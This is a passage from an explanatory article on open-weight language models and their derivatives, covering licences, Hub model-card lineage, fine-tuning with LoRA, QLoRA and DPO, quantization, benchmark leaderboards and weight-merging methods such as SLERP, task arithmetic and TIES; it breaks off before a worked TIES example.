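# Open-weight language models and their community derivatives: fine-tuning, merging, leaderboards and control after release

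## What is released when a model's weights are made public?

An open-weight language model is one whose weights anyone can download. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its weights are the numbers it learns in training and uses to compute each prediction. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, alter it and publish the altered copy. Since 2023, companies, researchers and hobbyists have published very large numbers of these altered copies, most of them on the Hub, Hugging Face's site for hosting models and datasets. The copies are called derivative models, and the model that directly supplied a derivative's weights is its parent.

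A language model's weights, also called parameters, are numbers arranged in large grids. The model turns text into lists of numbers, and its layers multiply those lists by the grids. In the simplest case, a layer computes y = Wx, where x is the input list, W is the grid of weights and y is the output list. Training starts with random values in W and adjusts them a little at a time, often over trillions of tokens, so that the model predicts the text better. Individual weights mean nothing by themselves; what the model learns about grammar, facts and reasoning is spread across them.

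Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Only about 104 billion are active at any one step, because a "mixture-of-experts" design sends each token through a few of the model's many sub-networks. Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) puts the download of its predecessor Kimi K3, which has the same number of weights, at 1.56 terabytes. That is about four and a half bits per weight.

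Some smaller files come with the weights. A configuration file specifies the number and shape of the layers, a tokenizer file contains the rules for splitting text into tokens, and there is usually code for running the model. Developers normally do not release the training data.

Developers often publish the same model in two versions. The pretrained version has learned only to predict text from a huge general collection, so it continues whatever text a user enters and may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. The instruction-tuned version has been trained further to answer requests, using sample requests with good replies and usually judgements about which of two replies is better. Safety training, which makes a model decline harmful requests, mostly happens at this later stage. It adjusts the same weights as the rest of training, and anyone who trains the model further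 can change them again. A download usually contains no separate safety component that a user would have to unlock.

### What a download allows

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines, and customers send requests through an app or an API (a way for one program to call another). The developer can log and filter those requests, close an account, or quickly replace the model. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through the service, but the resulting weights stay on the company's servers.

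A user who downloads the weights can run the model on hardware they choose, so confidential data can stay on their own machines. The model can also work offline. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone. A downloaded copy keeps working after the developer retires the model from its own service.

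Other companies can host the model too. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) pointed out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the planned release of the weights would let other organisations run and modify the model themselves.

People can make derivatives because they can change and republish the released weights. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article from a Chinese state outlet, gives one example of private use and one of public use. The display manufacturer BOE combined domestic open models with data from its production lines to build a model for its own factories. In Singapore, Alibaba and the national programme AI Singapore together produced Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, a derivative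 of Alibaba's Qwen for the languages of Southeast Asia.

### Open weights and open source

News reports and companies often call all of these models "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source software licences, has a stricter definition of open source AI. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. Developers may withhold data they cannot share, but they must still describe all of it, including where it came from and how they selected and filtered it. The same test applies to anything labelled "open source weights".

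Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the full data recipe. Its report also describes a fuller release by a Swiss public consortium, which trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code together.

A permissive licence does not by itself make a model open source AI. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data carry a licence that the Initiative has approved. But licences govern what people may do with the files, while the Initiative's definition of open source AI also concerns what the files contain. In *The ATOM Report*, a study of how people adopt open language models, Lambert and Brand (2026) consider "open-weight" the most precise term for models whose weights are available, regardless of licence or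 accompanying information.

The missing data recipe is a minor problem for someone who only wants to fine-tune a model, since fine-tuning needs the weights and some new data. It matters more to anyone who wants to know why the model behaves as it does, or whether its developer trained it on the questions from a public test.

### Forms of release and licences

In the simplest form of release, anyone can download the files. A publisher on the Hub can also gate a model, requiring users to log in, share contact details and accept terms before downloading it. The publisher approves requests automatically or one at a time. Meta has released many of its Llama models this way. Research-only release is more restrictive. In February 2023, Meta offered the first LLaMA only to researchers who applied, and only for non-commercial work. Within about a week, copies were circulating on file-sharing networks.

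A developer may also offer a model through an API before publishing its weights. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to API customers on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November.

Two of the common licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, come from ordinary software. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the work as long as the copyright notice and licence text stay with it. Apache 2.0 is similar, but adds a patent licence and requires people who change files to mark the changes. DeepSeek released its R1 model under MIT in January 2025, and OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 in August 2025.

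Meta instead wrote a "community licence" for Llama. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* noted in 2024 that Llama came under a modified licence and without information about the underlying data. The Llama 3 version permits commercial use and derivatives, but users must follow Meta's acceptable-use policy, and anyone who publishes a derivative must start its name with "Llama 3". Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out need separate permission.

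More recent custom licences set limits by revenue. In July 2025, Moonshot AI licensed Kimi K2 under the MIT text plus one paragraph, reproduced by Willison, which requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 keeps that requirement and adds a stricter one for "model as a service" businesses, which give third parties access to a language model and real control over its inputs, parameters or training data. If such a business and its affiliates together take in more than 20 million dollars over any twelve months, it must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 or its derivatives.

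The threshold counts all of the group's revenue, whether or not it comes from Kimi, so it applies to every large cloud company from the first day. The licence exempts internal use, so a bank of any size that runs K3 only for its own staff owes nothing. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports the same two conditions for K3.1 Pro.

Companies other than Moonshot also set their own licence terms. Tech.eu reports that Mistral Medium 3.5, from the French company Mistral AI, has a modified MIT licence with a revenue exception. The Hub page of Amazon's model Ergo lists a licence that Amazon wrote for the model. Anyone who plans to sell a derivative therefore has to read the parent model's licence, even if the licence has "MIT" in its name.

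Weights may not need a licence at all. The Open Source Initiative leaves open whether they are "free by their nature" or require a legal instrument, and expects courts and lawmakers to clarify this.

### Derivatives and the Hub's record of them

The Hub distinguishes four kinds of derivative:

- A fine-tune is a model that someone has made by training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data.
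- An adapter is a small set of added weights that its maker trains while the parent's own weights stay fixed.
- A quantization is a copy that stores the weights with fewer bits, so that the model needs less memory.
- A merge is a model that someone has made by combining the weights or layers of existing models without further training.

Quantization determines who can run a large model. Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters take up about 2.2 terabytes at 16 bits each and roughly a quarter of that at 4 bits, which is still far too much for a home computer. Amazon published the model at 16, 8 and 4 bits, with the 4-bit version as the default. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* lists sixteen graphics processors for the 16-bit version, eight for the 8-bit one and four for the 4-bit one, but the processors are not all of the same type, so the counts are only a rough comparison.

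Derivatives can have derivatives of their own. One person fine-tunes a model, another merges the result with somebody else's fine-tune, and a third quantizes the merge. The chain of parents behind a model is its lineage, and on the Hub the evidence for it sits mainly in the model card. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes this as a README file whose text should cover the model's intended uses, limitations, training and evaluation results. At the top of the file is a block of metadata that software can read, with fields for the language, datasets, licence and parent. The parent goes into a field called "base_model". For a merge the uploader lists two or more parents, as in this example from the documentation:

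```
base_model:
- Endevor/InfinityRP-v1-7B
- l3utterfly/mistral-7b-v0.1-layla-v4
```

The Hub infers from the upload whether the relation is "finetune", "adapter", "quantized" or "merge", and the uploader can also set it by hand. It shows the parent on the derivative's page and lets visitors search for a given model's descendants. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* calls this display a model tree, and advises publishers to keep quantized versions in a separate repository that links back through the "base_model" field. The field's name can mislead because people also use "base model" for a pretrained model, while the entry may well point to an instruction-tuned model or another merge.

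All this depends on what uploaders enter. Hugging Face does not require a card to publish a model, according to its *LLM Course documentation*. The header of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* has two lines for the licence ("other", with the name "modified-mit") and one for the software library, but none for a parent model. Lambert and Brand still rely on this record, identifying derivatives by their "base_model" tags, so their count omits any derivative whose maker left that field empty. Because each entry names only the immediate parent or parents, one blank field can also disconnect a model and its descendants from all their earlier ancestors.

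### Benchmarks, leaderboards and contamination

A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, gives people a quick way to compare the many available models. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science, recurs in the history of derivatives. Hugging Face's documentation includes an example of a model card that records a score of 64.59 on this benchmark for Yi-34B in the "25-shot" setting, in which 25 solved examples precede each question.

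A leaderboard is a public ranking of models, based on either benchmark scores or users' votes. The Yi-34B figure came from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which used benchmarks. On Arena, visitors vote on answers without knowing which models wrote them, and the site converts wins and losses into a rating on the Elo scale, known from chess.

The two methods can disagree. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) placed Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models on 3 December 2026, using an index that combines evaluation results. *AI 大模型周榜* (IT之家, 2026) reprinted Arena's overall ranking for the last full week of November, in which Kimi K3.1 Pro was 27th, five places below the older Kimi K3. Their ratings were 1483 and 1488 respectively, with error margins of 8 and 4 points. Under the usual Elo formula, a five-point lead corresponds to winning about 50.7 per cent of comparisons,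 so their order carries almost no information. IT之家 cautions that the votes reflect preference and that gaps within the margin of error count as ties.

Contamination can make benchmark scores misleading. It occurs when a model's training data contains benchmark questions, or close copies of them, so that the model can score well by recall. Most developers withhold their training data, so outsiders usually have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour. A derivative can inherit contamination from any of its parent models or acquire it from its own fine-tuning data.

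### Who releases open weights in late 2026

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 open language models and sort their developers by headquarters. Most of the developers are based in China or the United States. The newest entrant, Amazon (2026), announced Ergo on 1 December. Two days later, Raschka ranked Ergo first among American open-weight models but behind Kimi K3.1 Pro overall, and placed both some months behind the best closed models. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia plans to expand its Nemotron family.

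| Developer | Country | Family | Recent model | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Qwen 3.8 | Tech.eu |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | Kimi K3.1 Pro | TechNode |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | IT之家 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | China | GLM | GLM-5.3 | Amazon |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo | MiMo V2.6 Flash | IT之家 |
| Mistral AI | France | Mistral | Mistral Large 4 | Amazon |
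| Amazon | United States | Ergo | Ergo | Amazon |
| Meta | United States | Llama, Muse | Muse Spark Open | Amazon |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron | Nemotron 3 Super | Lambert and Brand |
| OpenAI | United States | gpt-oss | gpt-oss-120b | Lambert and Brand |

Google (Gemma), Microsoft (Phi), IBM (Granite) and several smaller laboratories also publish weights. Most older derivatives were built from models that are not in the table. Lambert and Brand write that people built on the first two generations of Llama and on Mistral's early models through most of 2023; Llama 3 took over in the second half of 2024, and Qwen after that.

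## How do independent developers fine-tune a released model?

An independent developer usually starts from a released model of moderate size, collects hundreds or thousands of example conversations, and trains the model to reproduce the answers in them. Some developers then train it further on pairs of better and worse answers. The developer then usually compresses the model, describes it in a model card and uploads it to the Hub. Free software handles most of the work, and a small training run can cost less than twenty dollars on rented hardware.

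### Choosing a parent

The parent model has to fit in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) the developer owns or can rent, so most hobby projects use models with roughly 1 to 32 billion weights. The licence also has to permit the intended use. The developer then chooses between the pretrained and the instruction-tuned version. An instruction-tuned parent needs fewer examples, but new training can weaken abilities it already has.

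Developers often use public test scores to choose a base model. *WRAVAL* (2026), which fine-tuned small models as writing assistants, used public reasoning benchmarks to pick its candidates. Preferences have shifted quickly. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen's share of new fine-tunes and adapters rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44 per cent to 11 per cent. Qwen models come in many sizes, including several that run on a single home GPU.

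### Assembling data

Each training example pairs a prompt with the answer the developer wants. People can write both, as volunteers did for Open Assistant 1, a public collection of conversations whose English part yields 3,468 opening exchanges. Writing at that scale takes a lot of people, so many developers now use a stronger model to generate the answers. In this method, called distillation, the developer sends prompts to a large "teacher" model, saves its answers, discards the bad ones, and trains a smaller "student" model on the rest. The student learns to assign high probability to the words in those answers. The developer needs only the teacher's text, so a closed model can also be a teacher.

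A Hub user called Jackrong has published a series of these distilled models. For *Qwen3.5-27B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled*, Jackrong fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on examples that came mostly from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Jackrong converted all the examples to one format, with the reasoning between two markers and the final answer after it. These projects often use other people's data. According to the model card for *Qwen3.5 27B GLM5.1 Distill v1*, its examples came from a large set that another user had generated with GLM-5.1. Jackrong cleaned that set and trained the model on a filtered part of the cleaned version.

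Filtering is harder for computer code, where the usual check is to run a program's tests. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) uses a check that takes fewer resources. The team gave a teacher model a randomly chosen function from a software project and a vague instruction to fix a certain kind of problem. The teacher made a change and wrote a description of it, then tried to reproduce the change from the description alone. The team scored each attempt by the share of lines in the first change that reappeared in the second, and kept those above a threshold. At the scales they tried, stricter checking made almost no difference to the trained model.

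Shen and colleagues point out that a student model seldom becomes much more capable than the teacher model whose outputs it learns from. A developer with no better teacher available may need reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts. This requires more infrastructure and works poorly if the model starts out too weak to succeed.

The content of the training answers also affects performance. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports an experiment in which adapters learned to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. Models trained to give only a verdict reached 78.7 per cent balanced accuracy, while models trained to also write a reason reached 82.7 per cent.

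### Training on example answers

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same objective as pretraining, predicting the next token, on the chosen examples. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The correct next token contributes 1.39 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.25, and 0.69 if the model gives it 0.5. The training software calculates how each weight affects the loss, a quantity called the gradient, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Developers commonly count only the answer's tokens in the loss, as Jackrong did, so that the model is not trained to write users' questions.

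Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and memory is the main obstacle. In a common set-up, each weight needs 2 bytes for its working value, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for two running averages that the optimizer keeps. At 16 bytes per weight, a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 112 GB, which is more than any consumer graphics card has. Activations, the intermediate results stored while processing each example, take additional memory.

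### Low-rank adapters

Most hobbyists avoid the problem by training an adapter instead, usually with a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA:

W' = W + BA

W is one of the parent's weight grids, and A and B are two much thinner ones. If W is 4096 by 4096, it has 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 16, B is 4096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4096, so together they hold 131,072 weights, or 0.78 per cent as many. Their product is the same size as W, but it can change the layer's output in only 16 independent directions. B normally starts at zero, so the model begins training as an exact copy of its parent.

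Most of the memory saving comes from the optimizer keeping gradients and running averages only for the small added matrices A and B (*Dr. Post-Training*, 2026). On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, *LoRA* (2021) reports 10,000 times fewer trainable weights but only a threefold reduction in memory, because the frozen parent model must still stay in memory.

QLoRA reduces the memory needed for the frozen parent model by storing it at 4 bits per weight, so a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 3.5 GB. Rank-16 adapters on all its weight matrices would add less than 1 GB, even at 16 bytes per trained weight. Activations need additional memory, but fine-tuning fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card.

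After training, the developer can add BA to W once and publish a complete model, or publish the adapter as a small separate file. *WRAVAL* chose the method because a phone can hold one parent model in memory and swap adapters as the user changes tasks.

Whether LoRA matches the quality of full fine-tuning depends partly on how carefully the developer configures it. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* argues that fine-tuning data contain far less information than pretraining data, so a small set of weights should be able to absorb them. According to Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the lab's experiments, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, well-configured LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67 per cent of the computation. But LoRA can be harder to configure. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that it is more sensitive than full fine-tuning to the learning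 rate, which sets the size of each update.

### Training on preference pairs

Example answers show a model what to write but not what to avoid. Preference data pair a preferred answer to each prompt with a rejected one, as judged by people or a stronger model. Earlier methods of training on preferences first trained a separate model to score answers, then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips both steps and trains on the pairs directly. This made it suitable for people with one or two GPUs, and many models on the Open LLM Leaderboard were trained with it.

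The method compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before DPO began. Write p for the probability that the model in training gives to a whole answer, p₀ for the frozen copy's probability, y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( β [ log( p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become since the start, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. Training widens the gap between them. At the start both are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the first rises to 10, the second falls to −10, and β is 0.1. The bracket is then 20, σ(2) is 0.88, and the loss drops to 0.13. A larger β makes the loss level off after a smaller change, which keeps the model closer to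 its starting point.

The loss in direct preference optimization (DPO) depends on the gap between the likelihoods of the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster. A model trained with DPO also picks up whatever the judge liked, including length or a confident tone. The best-known early example is Zephyr, a 2023 chat model from a Hugging Face team. The team fine-tuned Mistral 7B on generated conversations and then applied DPO to answers that GPT-4 had scored.

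### Quantizing and publishing

The finished model usually stores 16 bits per weight, so 27 billion weights take 54 GB. To quantize it, conversion software divides the weights into small blocks, picks a scale s for each block, and stores each weight w as the whole number q nearest to w/s. The model then uses s × q in place of w. Four bits allow 16 values of q, for example from −8 to 7. If s is 0.01, a weight of 0.037 is stored as q = 4 and used as 0.04. A 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight.

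At four bits each, the 27 billion weights would take up 13.5 GB. Jackrong reports that the 4-bit version uses about 16.5 GB of GPU memory when running, which fits on one 24 GB card. The extra memory is for the scales, some parts stored at higher precision, and the working memory for a conversation. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that the use of quantization among models downloaded from the Hub grew about fivefold between 2020 and 2025.

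Quantizing a model rounds its weights, which discards information, so developers who want others to build on their work also upload the 16-bit weights or the adapter. One developer released a fine-tune of Qwen3.6 27B only in GGUF, a file format popular for running quantized models at home. A reader asked for the original files because a faithful conversion for Apple computers was impossible without them.

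The last step is writing the model card. Jackrong's card lists the parent model and two datasets, and links to the training notebook and a PDF guide. Anyone who wants to repeat the work can start from the card.

### What it costs and what it gains

Data and experiments can cost more than the training run. *FinLoRA* (2025) reports training adapters for Llama 3.1 8B on financial data with four Nvidia A5000 GPUs. The runs took 14 to 16 hours and cost between $14.66 and $16.54 at rental prices. Shen and four colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI spent a total of about $2,000 on data generation and training for a 32-billion-parameter coding model. It solved 49.5 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, or 54.2 per cent when it could process twice as much text at once. They estimate that reaching the same level with reinforcement learning would cost 26 times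 as much. The team gave its teacher model sample problems from SWE-bench Verified as a guide to format, but states that none of the benchmark's bugs or issues went into the training data.

Scores before and after training show how uneven the gains are. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* (2026) describes four attempts to make the model work better inside coding "harnesses", programs that let a model read files and run commands. All four used QLoRA, two for a harness called OpenHands and two for one called Pi. The table gives their results on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, together with those of Jackrong's *Qwopus3.8-27B-Flash*, a later and much larger effort.

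| Derivative | Training data | Test | Parent | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, version 1 | about 1,000 task records | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 24.7% | 34.8% |
| OpenHands, version 2 | about 1,500 task records | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 24.7% | 23.6% |
| Pi, version 1 | about 1,600 task records | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 42.7% | 28.1% |
| Pi, version 2 | about 1,200 task records | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 42.7% | 40.4% |
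| Qwopus3.8-27B-Flash | about 150,000 examples, then reinforcement learning | MMLU-Pro, 2,500 questions | 92.7% | 91.3% |

Only one of the five derivatives beat its parent, and that result is uncertain. Each Terminal-Bench figure comes from a single run, and with 89 tasks the standard error of a difference is about seven points. The OpenHands parent also ran at 8 bits and its derivatives at 4, so the comparison mixes the effect of fine-tuning with that of lower precision. The drop for Pi version 1 is larger. Most of its training examples came from closed models and lacked those models' reasoning, and the trained model made faulty tool calls and got stuck in loops. For version 2, the developer used open-weight teachers, whose full reasoning was available, and recovered most of the loss. Version 2 also had only one hour per task, while the parent had three.

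Jackrong wanted a faster model. He started with about 1.5 million teacher-written examples and kept the best tenth. The resulting model wrote 9.9 per cent less text than its parent across mathematics, physics and chemistry questions. The reduction came from the longest answers, while the median answer got longer. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, dropped by 1.45 points.

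Developers' own reports of higher accuracy need similar care. The card for *Qwopus3.6-27B-v2* claims a gain of 2.57 percentage points on 350 MMLU-Pro questions, which is nine more correct answers. Jackrong claimed that *Qwen3.5-9B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled-v2* was more accurate at coding than its parent. In a later comparison for *Qwopus3.5-9B-v3* that allowed longer answers, v2 solved 135 of the 164 problems, the parent solved 136, and v3 solved 144.

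### Style, skills and new facts

Fine-tuning quickly changes the form of a model's answers. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on short factual questions, and the model learned the question-and-answer format within one or two passes through the data. Tone is also easy to change. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) reports training adapters for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on sets of 100 to 9,000 examples.

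Teaching a model a narrow skill takes more data but is still affordable. Shen and colleagues trained a model only on examples from Django, a large Python project, and it matched its teacher on that project after 8,000 examples, at a cost of about $1,300. Training on general coding data did not match the teacher on Django, even with twice as many examples.

New facts are harder to add by fine-tuning, because learning them can make a model forget others. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on a set of questions, half of which it already answered reliably and half of which it never got right. To measure forgetting, they set aside other questions it could already answer. The model eventually learned about 95 per cent of the new facts, but as it did so, its accuracy on the set-aside questions fell from a peak of 93 per cent to 78 per cent. When the team left the new facts out of training, accuracy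 stayed at about 96 per cent, so learning the new facts caused the loss.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale with ordinary instruction data, where the facts are incidental. The team trained the model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. After training, a judge model chose its answers 50.5 per cent of the time, up from 38.8 per cent. Its accuracy on set-aside facts rose and then fell, ending 2.6 points below its starting point.

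Answers that contain unfamiliar facts may also teach a model to guess. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) checked the claims in the Open Assistant answers against what Qwen 3 4B could recall. Of the claims that required factual knowledge, about a fifth were not reliably known to the model. They removed those claims and trained the model on the rest. In biographies that the trained model wrote, the share of supported claims rose from 36 to 56 per cent. Much of that improvement came from refusals, which rose from 4 to 252 out of 500 requests, and the model made about half as many correct claims in total. Becker and colleagues recommend adding knowledge by letting the model look up documents or by continuing pretraining on much more text.

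Researchers disagree about why the forgetting happens. *MixSD* (2026) attributes it to training on text that the model would be unlikely to write. Kaplan and colleagues attribute it to interference between similar facts. When they taught the model facts about invented places with realistic names, it forgot facts about real ones, but teaching it a million facts about random strings of characters did almost no harm. Both explanations lead to a similar remedy, which is to keep the model's outputs close to what it would have produced anyway. Kaplan and colleagues penalised departures from an earlier copy of the model, which cut the loss from 15 points to about 2.

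LoRA alone offers less protection against forgetting. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* cites evidence that LoRA shifts a model's word choices less than full fine-tuning does. But when Kaplan and colleagues tried LoRA at several ranks, the model still forgot nearly as much as with standard training. *FinLoRA* reports almost no change in general ability after adapter training on financial data. However, the original Llama model scored only 22.9 per cent on MMLU, a four-option test on which guessing gives 25, so it had little measured ability to lose.

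## How does merging make a new model without further training?

Merging combines the weights of existing models by arithmetic. If a weight is 0.30 in one model and 0.34 in another, averaging gives 0.32, and software repeats the calculation for billions of other weights. This requires no training data and usually no GPU. Most methods produce an ordinary model that is the same size as each of the original models and takes the same compute to run. The effect of any one weight depends on the others, so it is not obvious that the merged model should work.

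### Why an average can still work

Researchers treat a model's weights as the coordinates of a point in weight space, which has billions of dimensions. Fine-tuning moves that point only a short way. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Models are Super Mario* that supervised fine-tuning typically changes each weight by no more than 0.002. Two fine-tunes of the same parent therefore stay close to each other, usually within one region where the loss is low. Points on the straight line between them tend to lie in that region too, a property called linear mode connectivity.

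Researchers test for this property by building models along the line:

θ(α) = (1 − α) θ₁ + α θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the complete weights of the two models, and α runs from 0 to 1. A dip in accuracy partway along the line is called a barrier. Khan, Kumar R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, looked for a barrier between two training runs of Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions. The runs started from the same weights and differed only in random seed. On 743 questions, accuracy at the worst point on the line was 0.7 percentage points below the average of the two ends.

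Shared training history seems to make merging possible. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which networks that had shared part of their training could be averaged without losing accuracy, whereas averaging networks trained entirely separately could cause a catastrophic drop.

Closeness explains why a merged model still works, but not why it should have the skills of both models merged into it. The usual explanation is that fine-tuning moved the two models' weights in different directions. A task vector is the fine-tuned weights minus the weights before fine-tuning, τ = θ − θ₀. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) found that the task vectors of image models were typically close to perpendicular, so moving along one hardly moves the model along another. The largest exceptions were similar tasks, such as two that involve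 reading digits.

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as the critical assumption behind adding task vectors. It also warns that a model's outputs depend nonlinearly on its weights, so the effects of two changes need not add up. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) tested the linear explanation directly by replacing image models with linear approximations, in which the effects of weight changes do add up exactly. Combining the task vectors in these approximations gave significantly lower accuracy than combining them in the real models, so the linear part of a model's response cannot be the whole explanation.

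### When merging fails

Averaging combines each weight in one model with the weight in the same position in the other, so the two models' grids of weights must have the same shape. An 8-billion-parameter Llama therefore cannot be averaged with a 70-billion-parameter one.

Two models of the same shape can still be incompatible if they come from different parents. Suppose a layer has two units, one responding to dates and the other to names. Swapping the units, along with all their connections, rearranges the model's weights but doesn't change its outputs. Averaging the original with the rearranged copy produces two identical units, each responding half to dates and half to names. Separately trained models differ in this way throughout, since nothing in training fixes the order of the units.

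Some methods, such as Git Re-Basin, reorder one model's units to match the other's before merging. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) reports that these methods were not yet as widely used or as successful as merging models with a common starting point. Other techniques can join models with different architectures, but they require more training.

Tokenizers cause a similar problem. A language model has a grid with one row for each token in its vocabulary. If two models use different tokenizers, row 5,000 may represent "river" in one and a punctuation mark in the other, and the average of the two rows represents neither. This can also happen with fine-tunes of a single parent if one developer has added tokens.

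### Averaging and SLERP

Linear averaging gives each model a share a of the result:

θ = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + aₙθₙ, where the shares add up to 1

A merge of several fine-tunes made with the same recipe is sometimes called a model soup. Khan and colleagues averaged four runs of Laya that differed only in their random seed. The merged model scored 0.3 points above the individual runs, which is within the margin of error, so it could replace all four without losing accuracy.

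SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, moves along an arc instead of a straight line. Shoemake published it in 1985 as a way to animate rotations. For two models at an angle Ω, the formula is

θ(t) = [ sin((1 − t)Ω) θ₁ + sin(tΩ) θ₂ ] / sin Ω

where t runs from 0 to 1. The arc preserves length, which averaging does not. The midpoint between two vectors of length 1 at a right angle has a length of only 0.71 on the straight line, but 1 on the arc. Fine-tunes of the same parent usually lie at a small angle to each other, however. At 10 degrees, averaging shortens the vector by just 0.4 per cent, so the two methods produce almost the same model. The formula uses a single angle and so takes only two models. Anyone who wants to merge three has to do it in pairs, and the order affects the result.

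### Task arithmetic

Task arithmetic adds scaled task vectors to the parent:

θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

Adding one task vector to the parent with λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model. With n task vectors and λ = 1/n, the result is the average of the n fine-tuned models. Larger values of λ keep more of each change but move the model further from its parent. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by testing several values on held-out examples.

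They also subtracted task vectors. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, on toxic internet comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 57 per cent. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model lowered its share to 0.8 per cent and made it only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

A third use of task vectors resembles an analogy. To classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative without labelled Yelp examples, researchers took a task vector learned from labelled Amazon reviews, added one learned from unlabelled Yelp text, and subtracted one learned from unlabelled Amazon text. For the language model T5-base, this raised accuracy on Yelp from 92.3 to 93.0 per cent, compared with 93.4 per cent from training on labelled Yelp reviews.

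### TIES and DARE

Yadav and colleagues identified two ways in which averaging weakens useful changes. A weight may matter greatly to one model while the others barely changed it, so the average dilutes the important change. Two models may also have moved the same weight in opposite directions, so their changes cancel. Their method, TIES, stands for "trim, elect sign and merge":

1. Trim: keep the largest k per cent of the changes in each task vector, ignoring sign, and set the rest to zero.
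2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the trimmed changes from all the models. The sign of the total is the elected sign.
3. Merge: for each weight, average only the non-zero changes that have the elected sign.

The software then multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the parent. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) writes the last two steps for a single weight p as

θₚ = θ₀,ₚ + λ · (1/|Aₚ|) · Σ τ̂ᵢ,ₚ

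where τ̂ᵢ is the trimmed task vector of model i, Aₚ is the set of models whose change to p has the elected sign, and the sum runs over that set. Trimming is possible because most changes contribute little. When Yadav and colleagues kept only the largest 20 per cent of changes in each of eleven fine-tuned models, average performance was about the same as with all of them.

An example with four weights and two task vectors, A and B, shows how the results differ. In this example, TIES keeps the top half of each vector and λ is 1.

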